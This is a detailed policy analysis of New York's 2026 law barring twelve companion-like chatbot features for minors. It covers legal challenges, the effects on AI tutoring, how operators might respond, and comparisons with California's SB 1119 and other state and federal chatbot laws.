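A challenger in New York would have to survey companion apps, general assistants, games and much else, then show that the law's improper bans on harmless opinions and praise are substantial compared with its proper bans on promoting suicide or sending children sexual material. That is hard to show for the act as a whole, but much easier for paragraph (c) or (d) alone, where a large share of the forbidden replies is harmless.

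In California, NetChoice lost its facial free speech arguments on appeal but won on vagueness in the same ruling. If a New York court reasoned similarly, Tech:NYC's claim that the law is vague would be more useful in court than its claim that the law is overbroad, even though the law's breadth is easier to demonstrate.

### Lawsuits, rules and federal moves so far

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued over the chatbot law, and Attorney General James didn't appear to have proposed any rules under it. On 17 November she announced a unit for AI safety and enforcement, known as ASSET, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will focus mainly on the RAISE Act, but it will also help enforce the chatbot law and draft new policy, so clarifying rules may well start there.

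Besides its case against New York's SAFE for Kids Act, NetChoice sued in November over the state's requirement that social media platforms display mental health warnings (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). It argues that the state is forcing companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. The chatbot law mostly forbids speech rather than requiring it, so a NetChoice win in the warning-label case would help the chatbot law's opponents only indirectly.

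Anyone who wants to block the law before 1 January has reason to sue soon. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, arguing among other things that it was overbroad. xAI sued nearly three months after the governor signed the ban and five days before it took effect. The judge refused to block the ban, mainly because of the delay and because xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. In New York, more than half of the time between the signing and the start date has passed.

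The federal government could also sue. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with President Trump's policy of minimal regulation. In April the department joined xAI's case against Colorado's AI law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported, though the department's announcement didn't mention the task force. The department doesn't seem to have acted against New York's chatbot law.

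One of the task force's stated grounds is that a state is regulating interstate commerce, but that argument would be awkward here because the act doesn't apply when the user is physically outside New York. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also told officials drafting a national law not to propose overriding state child safety protections. That instruction covers proposals to Congress, not lawsuits, but it makes a children's chatbot law an odd first target for the task force.

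Congress could override New York's law. A draft called the Great American AI Act would limit state AI laws, and a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it. James has joined other attorneys general from both parties in opposing such federal limits. According to StateScoop, the draft was still out for comment in mid-November and no member had introduced it, so the draft is very unlikely to affect New York's law before the law takes effect.

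## Could minors lose AI learning tools?

The chatbot law still lets operators offer a child of any age a chatbot that lacks the twelve features, so no learning tool becomes illegal on 1 January. Minors would lose a tool only if its operator decided that a version without those features was too expensive or too risky to provide. It is much more likely that they would keep the tool but find it less helpful, which would be a smaller loss.

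Tech:NYC seems to have had both losses in mind. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, gives a fuller account of its statement than the news coverage did. The group called the law deeply flawed and said the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. Brinsa also lists Google and Meta, which both offer chatbots to the public, among its members, so Tech:NYC is partly predicting what its own members will do.

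### A week of algebra

Suppose Daniel, a 15-year-old in Buffalo, uses a general assistant for his algebra homework from Monday to Thursday, starting a new session each day. On Wednesday he also asks for help with an English essay. The verdicts below are the same whether the operator knows his age or has never checked it.

| Day | What the chatbot writes | Verdict | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
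| Monday | "Subtract 3 from both sides, so 2x = 8." | Allowed | None applies |
| Monday | "Correct, and you checked your answer." | Probably allowed | (d) Flattery |
| Monday | "Brilliant! You're a natural at maths." | Probably forbidden | (d) Flattery |
| Tuesday | "Are you getting frustrated?" (he hasn't mentioned his feelings) | Forbidden | (e) Emotions |
| Wednesday | "I think your first paragraph is the weakest." | Forbidden | (c) Opinions |
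| Wednesday | "The first paragraph doesn't state your argument." | Allowed | (c) covers only what the chatbot frames as its own opinion |
| Wednesday | "As your tutor, I'd like you to redo question 5." | Forbidden | (b) Relationships and authority |
| Thursday | "On Tuesday you lost track of minus signs, so watch for them here." | Unclear | (f) Old personal information |

The chatbot can explain every step of the algebra, set more exercises and mark the answers. Most of the forbidden replies have a legal version that serves nearly the same purpose. The chatbot can ask which step is unclear instead of whether Daniel is frustrated, and it can suggest another try at question 5 without calling itself his tutor.

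But a good human tutor often notices that a pupil is losing heart before he says so, and the chatbot isn't allowed to comment on it. If Daniel gets three questions in a row wrong, the chatbot is allowed to offer an easier one, but not to say that he seems discouraged. Brinsa points out that even acknowledging that an assignment is frustrating could be a problem if the pupil hasn't mentioned frustration. "Many people find this topic hard" is safer because it describes the topic rather than Daniel's emotions.

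If Daniel writes "I'm too stupid for this", the chatbot may respond to the feeling, but some wordings could break the law. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be encouragement or forbidden flattery. The sentence has a bigger problem under (a), which bars the chatbot from suggesting that it has human emotions such as pride.

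Thursday's reminder is the hardest case to judge, and it matters most for tutoring, since teaching someone over several months depends on knowing what they tend to get wrong. Whether the law allows the reminder depends on the ambiguous phrase "matters personal to the user". On the narrower and more natural reading, trouble with minus signs isn't personal, so the chatbot can mention it. But a cautious operator may switch off memory for minors because that is easier than sorting personal facts from academic ones.

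The law clearly restricts the use of health information. If Daniel said on Tuesday that he has dyslexia or panics in exams, the chatbot is not allowed to use this on Thursday. Brinsa relays a more alarming example, also from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn her.

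Operators can avoid some of this. The law's text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), restricts only information "acquired from the user", so a teacher or parent could record that Daniel has dyslexia, and the chatbot could use that information all year. An operator could also store an adjustment, such as short paragraphs and large type, without storing the diagnosis. But a teenager who uses a free assistant alone may have no adult to enter this information.

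A restricted version also has to work almost every time. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether one unexpected reply could make an operator liable. Language models don't follow instructions perfectly. If an assistant sent New York's minors a million replies a day and one in 10,000 flattered the user, it would send 100 flattering replies a day.

An operator can catch most slips by having a second program check each reply before the user sees it. The check costs money and will block some harmless replies. A large company can manage both, but for a free homework app with three employees they could be a reason to shut minors out.

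### A tutor that can discuss only mathematics

Now suppose Daniel uses a tutor that can discuss only mathematics. If no exemption applies, the verdicts are the same, except that the essay case doesn't arise. Compliance is easier, though, because the tutor has fewer occasions to flatter or console him. If an exemption does apply, the entire prohibition no longer applies, and the tutor may praise Daniel, ask how he feels and use everything he has ever told it.

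No exemption mentions education. The closest one covers chatbots that provide "research or technical assistance" and can't respond on other topics. "Research assistance" describes a library tool that finds sources for a history project well, but neither phrase obviously describes a chatbot that teaches algebra. "Technical assistance" might include help with a technical subject, but it more often means help with equipment such as a printer.

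The bill's history doesn't settle the question. The Business Council of New York State complained on 9 May that the bill had no exemption for educational technology, and the sponsors added this one on 1 June. They may have intended it as a partial answer, but they could easily have included the word "education", and a court may conclude that they left it out on purpose. Until the attorney general or a court interprets the exemption, the operator of a maths tutor would take a real risk by relying on it.

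If Daniel tells the maths tutor he wants to hurt himself and it replies with the number of a crisis line, it has arguably responded on a topic outside its purpose, so it may no longer qualify for the exemption. The operator could instead have a separate filter show a fixed message, which arguably isn't a response from the chatbot. The attorney general probably wouldn't sue over a crisis line, but the drafters should have provided for this case.

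A lot of learning software doesn't need an exemption, because the law covers only generative AI with a natural language interface. A program that picks Daniel's next exercise based on his past mistakes and shows him hints a teacher wrote in advance isn't a covered AI companion, so it can keep and use his record for years.

### Tools that schools supply

A company that sells a reading assistant to a school district will usually be an operator, because it provides the chatbot to pupils. It's less clear whether a public school district can be one, because the act defines a "person" as an individual, partnership, corporation, association or "any other form of business enterprise", which doesn't obviously describe a public school. A private school, or a non-profit that offers language lessons, is more likely to be covered.

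Age checks are less of a problem in schools than elsewhere. A supplier that knows its users are ninth-graders can give them all the restricted version without asking anyone for a selfie or ID. If it wants to give teachers the full version, it must check that they are adults, and the act doesn't specify whether a school's staff list is sufficient proof.

A teacher might also log in and pass the laptop to a pupil. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026) reports that Bores said in the Assembly debate that the requirement concerns who is interacting with the tool, not who downloaded it or set it up. The summary is machine-written and gets his name and the law's start date wrong, so it is weak evidence of what he said. An operator that had properly checked the teacher's age would still have a good defence if it didn't know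 about the pupil.

New York City's one-year moratorium already keeps generative AI away from its public school pupils up to eighth grade. In the city's classrooms, the law will therefore mainly affect the AI trials in high schools for the rest of this school year. It also applies to the chatbots that pupils in all these grades use at home.

### What the industry argued

The Business Council made the fullest case about education in its May memo on earlier drafts of the bill. It warned that the bill would cover a school district's reading assistant, a non-profit's language lessons for underserved communities and a university's research tool for high-school students. The signed law probably still covers the first two, at least by applying to their suppliers. The university's tool might qualify for the research exemption.

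The signed law still seems to forbid one of the memo's examples, an AI tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", because it is a personal opinion, even though a human teacher might say it often. Some of the memo's other examples no longer apply, or never did. It cited a shopping assistant saying "I found three options for you", which broke a ban on personal pronouns that the sponsors deleted two days later. It also treated "How can I help you today?" as an emotional question, although it isn't about emotions.

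The memo's most serious argument is that students from poorer households, who use AI as a substitute for private tutoring, would suffer most if companies withdrew or restricted these tools. A family that can pay for a human tutor will still get praise, opinions and someone who remembers last week's lesson. But the size of the harm depends on how many tools disappear or become much worse, which the memo doesn't estimate. A free assistant that explains algebra without praising the student would still give these students most of what they use it for.

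CCIA went further in July, telling Hochul that the bill would "effectively eliminate" AI tutoring with adaptive personalisation, creative writing, and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. Daniel's week shows that this is an exaggeration for tutoring.

The claim that minors could lose AI learning tools is closer to the truth for tools that rely on role-play. Because (a) forbids a chatbot to present itself as a human character, a teenager learning French can't practise ordering dinner from a chatbot that plays a waiter, a history class can't question a simulated Abraham Lincoln, and an autistic teenager can't rehearse a difficult conversation with a pretend classmate. The chatbot can write out a dialogue for pupils to read, but that gives them little practice at conversation.

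CCIA also defended its proposed age limit of 13 by arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old playing video games. That is true, but the law mostly restricts how a chatbot presents itself, and the 16-year-old can still use it to research nearly any subject. A limit of 13 would solve all of Daniel's problems with his algebra tutor, but it would also remove the law's protection for 16-year-olds like Adam Raine.

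### What supporters answer

Supporters reply that homework help will remain available because it doesn't depend on companion features. In January the New York State Senate described Gonzalez's bill as barring chatbots from serving minors "when the technology contains certain unsafe features", so a company can keep serving minors by removing those features. The algebra example mostly supports their argument, but the conversation practice doesn't.

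Supporters of the law might not want an exemption for education. If children come to trust a homework chatbot like a friend, as Common Sense Media argued, a warm tutor that remembers everything is a likely place for the problem to begin. A broad exemption would also be easy to abuse, since the operator of almost any general assistant could call it educational. An exemption for school-approved tools would be harder to abuse, but it wouldn't help a pupil using ChatGPT at home.

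Privacy groups support the memory restriction. In an August letter backing a federal bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, EPIC (2026) welcomed limits that would stop companies from building an "open-ended memory of a child's past conversations" and objected to chatbots repeatedly drawing on a child's fears and insecurities. That objection is a good reason to stop a chatbot from bringing up what Daniel said about his parents' divorce, but it has little to do with remembering his trouble with minus signs. New York could preserve more of the tutoring, while keeping most of the protection, by stating that a record of schoolwork is not a personal matter.

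New York State United Teachers, the state's teachers' union, also supported the bill. In a model letter to legislators, it argued that the harms of chatbots "ripple into school settings" and leave educators to deal with academic and behavioural problems. When Hochul signed the law, the union's president, Melinda Person, said children deserve to learn and build human connections "without technology getting in the way", Yanes reported. The union has a stake in the issue because the software could do some of its members' work. But its members see pupils every day, and its support suggests that many educators don't share Tech:NYC's worry.

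Bores seemed willing to let minors lose access to some chatbots. Citizen Portal quotes him telling the Assembly that companies that can't make chatbots safe for children "should not make them available to children". On this view, the law would still be working as intended even if Tech:NYC is right that minors will lose some tools.

### How could operators respond?

*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) describes two options for operators, removing the features or checking ages. A third option is to refuse to serve minors at all.

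| Response | What Daniel gets | What an adult who declines an age check gets | Main cost to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the features for everyone in New York | A restricted chatbot | A restricted chatbot | A blander product for adults |
| Check ages, and give minors and unchecked users a restricted version | A restricted chatbot | A restricted chatbot | Two versions and a system of age checks |
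| Serve only people who pass an adult age check | Nothing | Nothing | Every minor and every adult who declines |
| Leave New York | Nothing | Nothing | The whole state |

Excluding minors is less attractive than it looks, because an operator can't reliably turn away only minors. The law treats users whose age hasn't been checked as minors, so a company like OpenAI or Google will want a restricted chatbot for adults who decline an age check. Once it has built one, letting Daniel use it takes little extra engineering.

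It does add some legal risk. The operator breaks the law if the restricted version flatters either Daniel or a 45-year-old whose age hasn't been checked, but the attorney general is much more likely to sue over Daniel. A large company can reduce this risk by testing the restricted version thoroughly, and it has a reason to keep teenagers because they may become paying customers.

Complying would remove most of what a companion app offers minors, because its characters could no longer claim to be people, claim to have feelings or remember earlier personal conversations. A small learning app may lose less, but if it has only a few hundred users in New York, it may find it cheaper to block users in the state than to build and test a second version. The learning tools most at risk are therefore probably small ones and those built around role play or emotional support, not the big general assistants.

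Minors could lose the most access at the start, because an operator that hasn't finished testing by 1 January may block them for a few weeks. By early December, no large operator appeared to have announced its plans for New York.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI did

Character.AI has already shut minors out of its main product. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company also announced new age checks. It did this before New York's chatbot law existed, but when families were already suing it and regulators were paying attention.

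This is a good precedent for companion apps but a weak one for tutoring. The teenagers mainly lost conversations with invented characters, though some of those characters offered help with homework. Character.AI also said fewer than a tenth of its users had reported being under 18, so it gave up a fairly small part of its audience.

OpenAI chose to keep its teenage users. It added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages to give those it took for minors a more restricted version. It said it would also use this version when it was unsure of someone's age, which resembles New York's rule for users whose ages haven't been checked. The restricted version would still need changes to meet New York's rules on opinions, flattery and memory. But OpenAI already has much of what it needs to comply, so New York's teenagers will probably still have ChatGPT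 in January.

### How much learning is at stake?

Researchers know little about how much AI tools help pupils learn. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) covered a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Both uses remain legal under the law, including having a chatbot write a whole essay.

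The kind of help an AI tool gives can affect how much students learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version, or without AI. The tutoring version had teacher-written hints and instructions not to reveal the answer. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, compared with students who had practised without it, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

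The tutoring version was safer because it gave hints and withheld answers, and New York allows both. The trial used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, so a modern tutor might well produce gains that last into the exam. But the result is a reason not to assume that a pupil who loses a chatbot learns less.

Neither the trial nor Education Week's account of the review isolates the effects of the features that New York restricts. A tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes for months could plausibly teach better than one that starts over each day. If operators switch off memory, losing it may be the law's largest harm to education.

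*"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"* (Brummelman and colleagues, 2014) tested how praise from human adults affects children. After 240 children copied a painting, some received ordinary praise, some inflated praise and some none. Children with low self-esteem were less willing to try difficult drawings after inflated praise than after ordinary praise, while children with high self-esteem were more willing. If chatbot praise works the same way, the ban on flattery could help the pupils who most doubt themselves, provided that operators don't respond by removing ordinary praise too.

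## Is it the strongest children's AI safety law in the United States?

New York restricts how a chatbot may talk to minors more tightly than any other state, and its age checks are among the strictest. But California's September 2026 law requires operators to assess risks to children, undergo independent audits and act when a child is in danger, and it lets children who are harmed sue. New York's chatbot law does none of this. So whether it is the strongest depends on the measure, which Steyer didn't specify.

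Others have made similar claims about laws in California and Washington State. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* describes the protections in California's law as the most comprehensive in the country. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* made its claim for Washington before California and New York had passed their 2026 laws. Steyer spoke seven weeks after California's governor signed that state's law, so he was presumably ranking New York's above it.

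A more neutral ranking puts the New York, California and Washington bills in the same category. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a consumer group's tracker last updated in June, sorts bills by how much they protect minors. It lists all three as protecting minors from manipulative features, and most other enacted laws as protecting them only from "extreme harms".

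### The laws compared

A law's strength depends mostly on which products it covers, what conduct it forbids, its age checks, any risk assessments or audits, who can sue, and the penalties.

At least twelve states have chatbot laws. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed eleven in June, when Hawaii's bill was still awaiting a signature, and Inside Privacy lists that bill among those since signed. All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Washington, Colorado and Georgia each added an unusually strict provision in 2026, so their laws and California's two make the best comparison.

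| Law | Starts | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Offer none of the twelve unsafe features to minors or to users of unknown age |
| California SB 243 (2025) | 1 January 2026 | Refer users in crisis to help; remind known minors to take breaks; keep sexually explicit material from them |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Assess and reduce risks to children; limit time and memory; prevent 14 kinds of output; submit to audits |
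| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Remind minors hourly that they are talking to an AI; prevent claims to be human and manipulative tactics |
| Colorado HB 1263 | 1 January 2027 | Estimate or obtain every user's age; avoid unpredictable rewards that keep minors chatting |
| Georgia SB 540 | 1 July 2027 | Remind minors hourly; give parents controls; limit human-like behaviour |

The next table covers the other measures. For Washington, Colorado and Georgia it follows Eichen and Leong's summaries.

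| Law | Products covered | Age checks | Assessments and audits | Who can sue | Highest penalty or damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Any generative AI that holds a conversation | Before offering any restricted feature | None | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | None | Annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
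| California SB 1119 | The same as SB 243 | Age signal from the device or app store, or protect everyone | Both | Public prosecutors and harmed children | $15,000 per child for an intentional violation |
| Washington | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | None | Published count of crisis referrals | Attorney general and injured users | $7,500 per violation in state cases |
| Colorado | Services that mainly simulate conversation | For every user | Annual reports | Attorney general | $5,000 per unlawful output |
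| Georgia | Chatbots designed to simulate a relationship | Before sexually explicit features | Published count of crisis referrals | Attorney general | $10,000 per user per day, for knowing violations |

### Where New York goes furthest

New York forbids its listed features outright. Fox Rothschild called it the first state to do so and noted that existing companion laws mostly require operators to take "reasonable measures" against bad behaviour. California's new law uses the same phrase. A Californian operator that tested its chatbot and filtered the replies can argue that its measures were reasonable even if one bad reply got through, but the text of New York's law gives operators no such defence.

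New York's list also covers more ordinary conversation. It bans all flattery, while Washington's law targets excessive praise and California's SB 1119, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". SB 1119 also has no general ban on a chatbot giving opinions or speaking as a child's tutor, though it bars the chatbot from claiming a special understanding of the child.

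Eichen and Leong report that most states exempt video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, and that several exempt narrow educational tools. New York exempts none of these by name. A game character that runs on generative AI and chats with the player is probably a covered AI companion under its law, and so is a smart speaker that can hold a conversation.

New York doesn't let operators accept a user's unsupported claim to be an adult. Only Colorado's age-check rule comes close, since it requires operators to estimate or obtain every user's age. California lets operators rely on an age bracket sent by the device's operating system or the app store. That bracket normally reflects the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child with a parent's old phone may well pass as an adult.

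Most of these differences make New York's law stricter, but not all of them make children safer. A ban on opinions about poems, for example, makes the law stricter but probably does very little for safety.

### Where California goes further

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, sets out what operators must do for children as well as what they must prevent. Operators must have a documented crisis protocol. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, provided this doesn't put the child at risk, or connect the child directly to a helpline.

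Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is looser, because it allows the helpline as an alternative to alerting parents. Notifying a parent becomes compulsory, where practicable, once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator must then keep the relevant records for at least three years.

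New York's chatbot law imposes no comparable duty. The state's 2025 AI companion law requires crisis referrals, but only from chatbots that meet the narrower definition, and it doesn't involve parents.

California also limits how long children can chat. By default, a session ends after an hour, a child gets two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots, and push notifications are off. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place for a teenager whose parents never link an account. New York would set no time limit for the same teenager, as long as the chatbot avoided the twelve features.

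This limit could interfere with homework more than anything in New York's law. California's definition probably covers many general assistants, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not its purpose. A 17-year-old revising chemistry with one could be cut off after two hours. OpenAI nonetheless supported the law and said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", as Lecher reported.

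California restricts chatbot memory more broadly than New York but handles the exceptions better. Operators must turn off memory of earlier conversations by default, whatever the subject, although the rules are looser for users aged 16 and over. The restriction doesn't cover information needed for the child's safety or to apply user preferences, including educational settings. A chatbot in California can therefore remember a peanut allergy or a threat of suicide, which New York's wording may forbid.

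SB 1119 also covers several harms that are missing from New York's list:

- encouraging a child to hurt other people;
- trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the "relationship" going;
- aiming advertisements at a child using what the child said in a chat.

The first is the most striking, because New York's bill banned promoting harm to others until its sponsors removed the ban in June.

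### Who can sue

California, Washington and Oregon let injured people sue over violations. New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, after the bill's sponsors dropped the private right of action in May.

California's SB 1119 lets a child sue only for actual harm caused by a breach of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or forbidden outputs. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Lawmakers removed punitive damages from the bill. SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors, so children in California may lose that law's minimum award of $1,000 per violation of those duties.

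Even so, a family in California could use these rules in a case like the Raines'. The operator would have had to document its risk assessment and crisis protocol, and the family's lawyers could ask for both. A family in New York would start with far fewer documents.

### Whose penalties are highest?

New York's $25,000 penalty for a single violation is the largest of any state in the table, but the total a company pays also depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose an operator knowingly lets its chatbot send each of 1,000 minors five sexually explicit replies a day for 30 days. All the states below restrict such content for minors.

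| State | How violations add up | Maximum civil penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 1119 | Per affected child, assuming one intentional violation each | $15 million |
| New York | Per user, on the likeliest reading | $25 million |
| Georgia | Per user per day | $300 million |
| Colorado | Per output | $750 million |

Colorado's maximum penalty is 30 times New York's, although its penalty per violation is a fifth as large. New York's maximum would be higher only if a judge counted every message as a violation there too. Judges rarely impose penalties close to these maximums, so the states' ranking matters more than the amounts.

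### The start dates favour New York at first

New York's law applies from 1 January 2027, but most of SB 1119's duties begin six months later. The first audits aren't due until 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released after that date. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. That probably exempts many smaller companion apps until then, and these may be riskier than the large assistants. They still have to carry out risk assessments.

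California may protect minors less in early 2027 than it does now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and the text does not appear to delay the deletion until the new duties begin. In that case, from January to July, neither law would require operators to remind children to take breaks. The general rules on crisis referrals and on disclosing that a chatbot is an AI would still apply.

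For those six months, Steyer's claim is much easier to defend.

### Forbid features, or make companies prove safety?

New York's law lists what a chatbot may not do, and the attorney general can sue over violations. California's SB 1119 also lists 14 kinds of output, but it relies much more on the company's own work. The operator must look for dangers, write down what it finds, reduce the risks and later let an outsider check.

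California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, in 2025, saying he wanted to protect children without a law that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He promised to work with lawmakers on another bill the following year, and SB 1119 was the result.

The case for New York's approach is that it doesn't depend on a company's judgement. An operator that makes money from lonely teenagers has a reason to conclude that its product is fairly safe, but under a ban that conclusion doesn't matter. The attorney general can read a chat log, find the chatbot telling a 13-year-old that it loves her, and sue without proving that she was hurt. A small firm also knows what to remove, at least for the clearer items on the list, and doesn't have to hire anyone to assess its product.

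New York's law restricts a list of chatbot features, so it can miss harms from features that aren't on the list. For example, a chatbot could tell a 12-year-old an endless adventure story every night until 3 a.m. without flattering him, mentioning feelings or claiming to be his friend. Even if he stopped sleeping and his schoolwork collapsed, the operator would probably have complied with the law. The attorney general can add features by regulation, but only those that simulate a relationship or deceive minors, so she couldn't easily add this one. The list also restricts some harmless replies.

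Under California's approach, the operator would have to assess the story chatbot's risks before releasing it, including severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm, and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it identifies. The same duty can produce different safeguards for a maths tutor and a fantasy companion. It also creates evidence, so if an operator's own tests showed that teenagers couldn't stop using the product, the operator would struggle to argue later that nobody could have known.

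This approach fails if companies treat the paperwork as the goal. Companies write their own risk assessments and pay their auditors. The auditor mainly reports on whether the operator has policies and follows them, so a company with good records could pass even if its product harms children. The full audit report is confidential when the attorney general obtains it, and parents see only a high-level summary. "Reasonable" is also vague, and courts may take years to settle what it requires of a chatbot.

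SB 1119's assessments also carry a legal risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit continued to block a requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act that businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful material online, because the requirement probably compelled speech. SB 1119's assessments may be easier to defend because they cover physical, psychological and privacy harms as well as discrimination. New York's bans on flattery and opinions raise a separate free speech problem.

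In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are failed ideas from social media regulation, and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents. Ambrose would therefore reject much of both laws, though California's parental controls and published safety policies fit the recommendations fairly well. New York's law fits them badly because it gives parents no role beyond making complaints.

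Gluck, the Future of Privacy Forum analyst quoted by ABC News, thought other states could adopt either approach when their legislatures reconvene in 2027. She saw New York's law as a sign that states are moving beyond disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots are designed. States could also combine the two approaches, with a short list of clear bans for the worst conduct and risk assessments for everything else. That would avoid disputes over the word "flattery" and still cover the story chatbot.

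Companies may not wait for that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, which compared the West Coast laws before SB 1119 passed, warned that differing rules could push operators to follow the most restrictive standard everywhere. That standard would be New York's for flattery and opinions, and California's for time limits.

### Proposals that would go further

The strictest option is to keep minors away from companion chatbots altogether. New York has already done this on social media platforms through a separate 2026 law, A10008C, which Public Citizen lists as a ban on AI companions for minors there. The state's five-year ban on selling AI toys also covers all such toys, regardless of their features.

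Other states have been more reluctant. A Minnesota bill would have barred companies from letting minors use chatbots for conversation, with civil penalties, but Public Citizen lists the proposed ban as having failed in 2026. Virginia's SB 796 would go further than New York's law by curbing emotional dependence in adults as well as children. It passed the state senate and carries over to 2027.

In Congress, the GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. For companion apps, it would be stricter than New York's law, which lets them serve minors once they remove the unsafe features. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). By early December, it didn't appear to have passed either chamber.

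The House has taken a milder approach. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that it passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June. In committee, the package had included the SAFE Bots Act, which Zweifel-Keegan described as requiring transparency, breaks after three hours of continuous use and mental health safeguards. Those requirements are closer to California's 2025 law than to New York's.

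Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, including measures on chatbots. The committee passed one of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously, but Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

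Senators had introduced at least two more chatbot bills over the summer. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that a bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children. Both bills seem narrower than New York's list.

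None of these federal bills appeared to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect. Any bill still pending then will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.
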